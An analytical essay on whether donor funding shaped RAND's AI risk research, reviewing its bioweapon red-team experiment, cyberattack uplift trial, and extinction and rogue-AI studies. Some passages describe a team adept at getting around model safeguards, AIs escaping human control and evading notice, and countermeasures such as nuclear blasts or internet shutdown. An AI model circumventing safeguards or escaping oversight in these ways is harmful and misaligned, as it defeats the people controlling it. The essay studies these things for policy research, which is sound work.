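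The examples also don't show how much effort went into each subject. A better test would compare the hours that RAND's staff spent on present harms before and after 2023, but only RAND could do that. Its revenue offers a partial check. Federal health agencies supplied $72.6 million in fiscal 2025, according to RAND, up from $55.7 million in the fiscal 2022 breakdown that InfluenceWatch copied from RAND's website. Foundations supplied $32.2 million, up from $18.4 million in the same breakdown. In the unofficial count, documents without AI technologies rose from 321 in 2022 to 388 in 2023, then fell to 309 in 2024. So there is little sign that the AI gifts shrank RAND's other work as a whole. They could still have drawn people away from less fashionable parts of AI policy, since most RAND researchers choose their own projects and can move to interesting, well-funded ones.

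Defenders of the gifts reply that researchers have more freedom with a donor's money than with a government contract. When Matheny advertised RAND's technology fellowship in 2023, he said fellows could decide how to spend about 80% of their time and would spend the rest on policy analysis for officials. He thought this kind of freedom had attracted talented people to RAND in its early years, when the Air Force paid for work far removed from bombing, such as geometry. An agency that uses AI to screen travelers is also unlikely to fund a harsh study of its own software, so private money may be the only way to pay for one.

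Critics object that gifts give researchers freedom mainly in the fields donors care about. Money for frontier AI does not obviously help someone at RAND who wants to investigate biased policing software, even if nobody forbids the project. But in September 2025, RAND's balance for general support, which donors have not tied to any field, was slightly larger than the total Open Philanthropy had committed to RAND for AI. RAND's leaders could spend some of that balance on research into bias and privacy without asking Open Philanthropy.

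## Whether the gifts changed what RAND concluded, 2023 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's gifts paid for more research on catastrophic risks from AI, but RAND's researchers could still find those risks smaller than the donor feared. In January 2024 they published an experiment in which chatbots gave no measurable help to people planning a biological attack. Almost two years later, another RAND paper concluded that AI models increase the danger. The experiment is fairly good evidence that no donor dictated RAND's findings, but much weaker evidence against subtler effects, which could come from whom RAND hires, how researchers frame a question, or which drafts they never publish.

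### The red-team experiment

In 2023 three RAND researchers studied whether a large language model would help a terrorist group plan a biological attack more than the internet alone would. They released an interim report that October, the month President Biden signed the executive order on AI. According to RAND's summary of Mouton's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, AI could generate "concerning text", but its operational impact was "a subject for future research". Officials therefore had examples of alarming text about three months before they could learn whether such text made any difference.

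RAND had a reasonable excuse for the delay. One of the published chat excerpts dates from September 22, three days after Jeff Alstott told the Senate that an experiment of this kind was still running. Experts then had to score the plans.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported the results in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They had recruited 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consulting firm, and formed 15 teams of three. The main comparison used 12 of the teams, each working on one of four fictional scenarios, whose attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a model labeled A in the report, and one had the internet and a different model, labeled B. Access was assigned at random. The teams had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per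 member, to write a plan.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), each judging only their own side. They met for two days to discuss disagreements before giving final scores. The researchers then multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root, which penalizes lopsided plans. Scores of 5 and 1 combine to 2.2, while two scores of 3 combine to 3.

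| Average score out of 9 | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Viability (the two combined) | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower for viability than teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The experts considered none of the teams' plans satisfactory.

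Judging from the chat logs and interviews, the models seem to have helped so little for two reasons. Model A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. Model B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought using it might have slowed them down.

Three extra teams showed how much the results depended on the people involved. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and they did badly even with a model. The third was skilled at getting around a model's safeguards and earned the highest score of any team, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to diligent reading of scientific papers. They also cautioned that only four experts had scored this plan, and that those experts had not held the joint discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

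The experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers estimated that it could detect a difference of about one point, which is more than a quarter of the internet-only teams' average, so a model that made plans 20% better would probably have gone unnoticed. Teams with model A scored 0.88 points higher on operational feasibility, with a p-value of 0.14. A real but modest benefit would produce roughly that result in so small a sample, but luck could easily produce it too. To detect a difference of 0.22 points, the researchers would have needed about ten times as many teams. They also tested only planning, not laboratory work, and only two models from the summer of 2023, both with safeguards.

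Some of the researchers' language was stronger than their study design could support. They wrote that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" the models' abilities, although they acknowledged elsewhere that their results could not disprove the risk. RAND went further in its press release, saying without qualification that the models "do not increase the risk" of biological attacks by terrorists or other groups outside government. Walsh (2024) quoted this claim in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that discussed the study's limitations. The report also contains an arithmetic error that makes biological attacks look rarer than they were. It counts 36 among 209,706 terrorist attacks and gives the share as 0.0001%, but the correct figure is about 0.02%.

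So the known errors and overstatements made the danger look smaller, the opposite of what one would expect if a worried donor had pressured the authors.

### How unwelcome the result was

The finding was awkward for some of RAND's leaders. Alstott had told the Senate in writing that existing models could already help people carry out biological attacks, and he oversaw the research portfolio that included this experiment. The researchers thanked him for that oversight and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, for emphasizing the importance of researching AI and biological risks. Neither man stopped publication, and RAND promoted the study in a newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), on the day it came out.

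It is less clear that the result displeased Open Philanthropy. The donor wanted to prevent catastrophes, so it had reason to want to know which dangers were real. Some effective altruists welcomed the study. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the movement's online forum, said that its writer had shared earlier claims about the danger in the movement's monthly newsletter, and that it therefore seemed important to "boost this negative result".

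The result also did not weaken the case for more research. Mouton and colleagues recommended larger experiments with more models, since later models might be more dangerous. They could have made the same recommendation, with more urgency, if they had found a large effect. A study concluding that further work on the subject was not worth the money would be stronger evidence of RAND's independence.

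AI companies also had an interest in the result. They gave RAND secure access to the models, which the report does not identify, and they stood to benefit from a finding that their products were harmless in this respect, even if such a null result might have disappointed a donor. Nothing suggests that the companies interfered either.

Matheny did not sound noticeably calmer in public after the results. Three months later, in April 2024, WIRED summarized his view that advances in AI were making it easier to learn how to build biological weapons, according to an excerpt in *RAND Corporation CEO On The Here-and-Now Dangers Of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He can be right about the trend even if the 2023 models gave no measurable help. But far more people hear a think tank's president than read its reports, and a donor who wants the public to pay attention to a risk might not much mind one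 cautious study.

### The 2025 paper on biological weapons

The title of RAND's later paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), almost contradicts the 2024 press release. Brent and McKelvey argued that safety assessments rely too much on the idea of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing something and can't easily write down. Under that idea, if making a biological weapon depends on such skill, there is less to worry about because a chatbot can't supply it.

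They disputed this with historical cases, including that of a Norwegian extremist who managed difficult chemistry and built a bomb. From these cases they listed what a person needs to succeed at a technical project, including only what a model can put into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a demanding laboratory task with a virus. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models could already help a motivated person develop biological weapons. They had made the same argument that June in a preliminary version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, writing that existing assessments underestimate the danger.

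Better models may explain part of the change. Brent and McKelvey used models about a year newer than the ones in the experiment, and AI improved a great deal in that year. But they did not report putting the same questions to models from 2023, so their paper can't show how much of the danger was new.

The change in method probably matters more. Mouton and colleagues tested whether people with a model did better than people without one, while Brent and McKelvey tested whether a model's guidance was correct and had no comparison group. Accurate guidance may still add nothing to what a determined person could find in a library. The teams in 2023 got some disturbing answers from the models, which Mouton and colleagues called "unfortunate" but did not count as harmful because similar information was already online. Some of those answers might have looked like evidence of risk by the standard of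 Brent and McKelvey's 2025 paper.

The two papers also had no authors in common, so the effect of the authors' judgment can't be separated from that of their methods. Mouton is an engineer, Lucas a political scientist and Guest a social statistician, while Brent is a molecular biologist. A biologist may be better at recognizing good laboratory advice, but might also be quicker to assume that a novice could follow it.

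Outside research in 2026 also suggests that the apparent size of the danger still depended on whether researchers measured written answers or laboratory work. In one experiment, novices with newer models were about four times as accurate on written biology questions as novices without them. A trial in a real laboratory produced less striking results.

The gifts don't explain the reversal very well, because RAND already had Open Philanthropy's money when it published the reassuring study. A critic could reply that the donor's AI commitments had since grown from $16 million to $42 million, making RAND more dependent on them. Two papers are not enough evidence to tell whether that mattered. But by 2025, AI companies and governments were also treating biological misuse as one of the most important emerging risks, so RAND's researchers could have taken up the concern without a donor suggesting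 it.

RAND published the experiment as a research report and the 2025 paper in Expert Insights, a series it describes as offering perspectives on policy issues. The 2025 paper is best read as an informed argument, although its title could lead a hurried reader to expect that it measured an increase.

### A trial for the British government

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial comparison because a government paid for it. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND to find out whether AI helps people with limited skills carry out cyberattacks. The researchers ran a randomized trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

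The participants tried to carry out three simulated attacks from beginning to end. Most of the differences between those with and without AI were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Half of those using AI had at least one request refused.

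The trial resembles the 2023 experiment in design and, broadly, in result. The trial had a government client, while the 2023 experiment relied on gifts and RAND's own income, so we would expect this similarity if the source of the money made little difference. But the subjects differ, and the British institute exists partly because its government worries about dangerous AI, so it might have welcomed a frightening result as much as Open Philanthropy would have.

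The trial measured how much AI helped people, not what AI could do by itself. Although the effect they found was modest, Aguirre and colleagues recommended that regulators require developers to report how much their models could help attackers. Many people worried about AI would like that recommendation, but such a rule can make sense even when today's effect is small.

### Human extinction and rogue AI

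Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed a study of whether AI could wipe out humanity. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he described his team as skeptical. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

The team set a strict standard for extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors might be enough to rebuild the population. The team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They thought some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible route to extinction, though an AI would somehow have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They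 thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but deliberately releasing much more potent greenhouse gases could.

An AI would also have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems involved, get people's help or at least escape their notice, and keep working after society collapsed. Vermeer thought someone might create an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps by accident, but that using it to cause extinction would be immensely difficult.

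A donor worried about AI could welcome some of these conclusions and dislike others. A team that began as skeptical concluded that extinction was "not absurd", and Vermeer supported more research on AI safety. But he rejected the argument for shutting down AI development, because he thought people should not give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. His position is partly a value judgment, which analysis of pathogens or gases could not settle.

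The study annoyed at least one group that shares the donor's concern. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argued that an AI in control of the world would not need advanced weapons, because it could order some people to kill others and would have almost unlimited time. The objection is fair, since Vermeer's team concentrated on whether an AI had suitable means of killing people, while the Observatory assumed an AI that had already taken power. A RAND team eager to please people who fear AI takeover would probably have made the same assumption.

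Vermeer did start from something close to that in a later paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumed that an AI had escaped human control, was spreading around the world, and threatened human welfare and the survival of the US government. He then examined three last resorts that the United States might be able to attempt quickly and alone.

One option for stopping a rogue AI was to disable electronics by detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude. Affecting a tenth of the world's land strongly enough might take about 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for an attack. Ordinary building materials would also protect many computers. Another option was to shut down the internet, but it has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown seemed infeasible. Nine of the twelve organizations that run the central servers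 of the internet's address book have their headquarters in the United States, but a capable AI might not need the address book. The last was to release specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Those programs do not yet exist, and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer concluded that none of these was likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before such a crisis, and that preventing one mattered most. This suits a donor that wants to prevent AI disasters. But it would be hard to honestly recommend setting off 150 nuclear explosions, and his conclusion seems correct on the evidence he gives.

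The donor's outlook matters more to the paper's starting point. Vermeer asked what to do about a rogue AI, so he did not estimate how likely one was. The paper therefore offers little to change the minds of readers who think the scenario is fantasy, but it gives those who already fear it another reason to worry. The choice of question can have this effect even if everything in the paper is true.

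Vermeer's rogue AI paper lists the donors who supported the work, including Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, while the three reports on AI security do not list donors. The paper came from RAND's center on the geopolitics of AGI, so donor disclosure seems to differ between centers.

RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, published in March 2026, also started from the need to prevent catastrophe, but its findings offered little encouragement to a donor who favors regulation. In three rounds in early 2025, researchers asked 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy to assess 11 kinds of measures for preventing AI catastrophes. The panel was not very optimistic that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and it became more skeptical as the rounds went on. RAND inferred that comprehensive federal action was unlikely soon.

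### The disagreement among RAND's experts

The panel that RAND publicized in March 2024 split on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, according to The Debrief. Alstott and Benjamin Boudreaux thought it did. Nidhi Kalra and Jonathan Welburn did not consider AI an irreversible threat at present, and Edward Geist was unsure.

The two who agreed, Alstott and Boudreaux, had different dangers in mind. Alstott was worried about weapons, while Boudreaux thought humanity could also lose its future without dying out, if people stopped doing anything meaningful or lost their connection to one another. Kalra pointed to humanity's resilience. In *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), RAND's newsletter on the event, Welburn expected people to get through a "technological shock", and Geist called AI a potential "amplifier for human stupidity".

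Three of the five therefore publicly declined to endorse the fear most closely associated with one of RAND's largest donors. But the split is also consistent with a milder form of influence. Alstott, who feared catastrophic misuse, ran the center that received the donor's money and had a large say in its hiring, while Kalra and Welburn could speak freely without affecting what that center published. With only five people on the panel, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

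The disagreement carried over into later work. Geist and Boudreaux both commented on a draft of Vermeer's rogue AI paper, so at least one gift-funded author heard from colleagues who had reached different conclusions about the danger. All five panelists, who are researchers themselves, agreed that independent research would be crucial.

### What other fields have learned about sponsors

Medicine has the best evidence on sponsorship, because reviewers can compare thousands of similar studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined research on drug and device studies. Studies sponsored by manufacturers had favorable results 27% more often than other studies, and favorable conclusions 34% more often. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their results. Standard checks for poor study design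 did not account for the difference.

A company can get a favorable result without falsifying data by testing its drug against a weak competitor, picking the outcome that looks best, or not publishing a disappointing trial. In a 2008 study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with US regulators, Turner and colleagues showed how much leaving trials unpublished can matter. The regulators considered 38 of the trials positive, and the companies had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished and 11 had been published in a form that made them look positive.

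These numbers don't apply directly to RAND. A drug company profits from one particular result, and often designs the trial and controls the data. Open Philanthropy has no product that a RAND study could help sell, although its main donors' foundation reportedly holds shares in Anthropic. It is also not known to have designed any of the studies described here. A false alarm could lead it to waste its own money on the wrong problem, whereas a drug company can profit from a false success for years. But a study of future AI, unlike a drug trial, has no patient outcomes that could correct its author's beliefs.

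Research on psychotherapy is a closer parallel, because the concern there is bias from researchers' convictions more than from products. Psychologists call a researcher's belief that one therapy is better than another "researcher allegiance." Munder and colleagues (2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found a moderate correlation, about 0.26, between researchers' allegiance and the success of the favored therapy in their studies. Some of this correlation could arise without bias, since people come to believe in treatments that work. But it suggests that a funder with a worldview could affect findings by supporting researchers who share it.

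### What the inconvenient findings rule out

A donor with crude control over RAND would probably not have allowed the 2024 experiment to appear as it did, so its publication is useful but limited evidence of independence. Suppose an institute under a donor's control would publish such a result one time in ten, and an independent one nine times in ten. Seeing it published should then raise the odds of independence, relative to control, ninefold.

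If the donor's influence is mild, an institute under it might publish the same result eight times in ten. Publication would then shift the odds toward independence by only nine to eight. These probabilities are invented, but the contrast between crude control and mild influence doesn't depend on their exact values. A few more inconvenient studies would make crude control even less plausible but leave mild influence about as likely as before.

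RAND's record offers some reason to suspect mild influence. Its interview question about compassion toward future generations could lead it to hire mostly people who read ambiguous evidence as a sign of danger. But Guest, who co-authored an experiment whose result did not confirm Open Philanthropy's fears, was an AI policy fellow and may have come to RAND through the training program that Open Philanthropy supported. If so, the donor's money helped bring in someone who reported that result, though one fellow's case is little evidence about the others.

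The choice of what to publish is the hardest to check. When the Army held back RAND's Iraq study, both the Army and RAND knew it existed, and a reporter eventually found out. A gift-funded study has no client waiting for it. If a team found that a feared danger was negligible and moved on to a more interesting project, nobody outside RAND would notice, and the team might not think of it as suppression.

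Judging by the evidence so far, Open Philanthropy probably did not control RAND's conclusions. Whether it influenced them slightly is unknown. If the conclusions were slightly biased, the researchers' shared assumptions are a more likely cause than any request from the donor.

### A way to test for subtler effects

Independent researchers could look for signs that gifts affected RAND's conclusions by comparing its gift-funded AI reports with its client-sponsored ones. They would need to know only whether each report was funded mainly by gifts or by a contract, not which donor paid for it. If a funding statement mentions gifts and operating income without giving the proportions, RAND could supply them.

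The researchers would first pair reports similar in subject, date and type. They should not pair an experiment with an opinion paper, or a study of 2023 models with one of 2026 models. The 2023 red-team experiment and the British cyberattack trial match tolerably in design but poorly in subject and date.

Another candidate for comparison is a 2024 assessment of six global dangers, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Department of Homeland Security paid for it (RAND, 2024), and RAND summarized it for a general audience in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). RAND's brief on the assessment lists Kalra and Emily Lathrop as authors, and both also worked on the extinction study. If gifts paid for the extinction study, readers could compare how gift-funded and government-funded work with at least one author in common treated AI.

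Someone else would then remove the authors' names, the center, the funding statement and the acknowledgments from each report. Two coders who did not know the purpose of the comparison would read the reports separately and score each one on several points:

- how serious the evidence in the body of the report shows the danger to be
- how serious the summary and press release make it sound
- how strongly the authors recommend new restrictions on AI
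- how much attention they give to the possibility that the danger is small

The researchers should score each report's evidence separately from its summary, because the Cochrane reviewers found a gap between results and conclusions in industry studies. If gift-funded reports had similar evidence to other reports but more alarming summaries, the bias would probably have entered during the writing. If the evidence itself was more alarming, the choice of question or method could be the cause. The researchers should publish their scoring rules and planned analysis before seeing any scores, so that they can't pick the comparison that best supports their suspicions.

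The number of reports would limit what a matched comparison could detect. At the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 34 pairs of reports to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a fairly large effect. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 200 pairs, probably more good matches than RAND's AI work could supply. Including reports from similar institutes would provide more pairs but would also introduce differences between institutions.

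A donor could have influenced RAND's conclusions even if its gift-funded and contract-funded reports agreed completely. If RAND hired people who shared the donor's outlook and they worked on both kinds of report, all the reports might lean the same way. To check for this, RAND could give the data from a finished experiment to outside analysts with different views on AI risk, without showing them its conclusions. Their interpretations might differ from RAND's for good reasons, but a consistent difference in one direction would need an explanation.

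Neither exercise would reveal studies that RAND abandoned. To disclose those, RAND could keep a public register of its gift-funded projects, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. RAND would record each project's question and method at the start, and later whether it had published a report and, if not, why. Entries for projects involving dangerous biological information could be vaguer, with the details available to a trusted outside reviewer.
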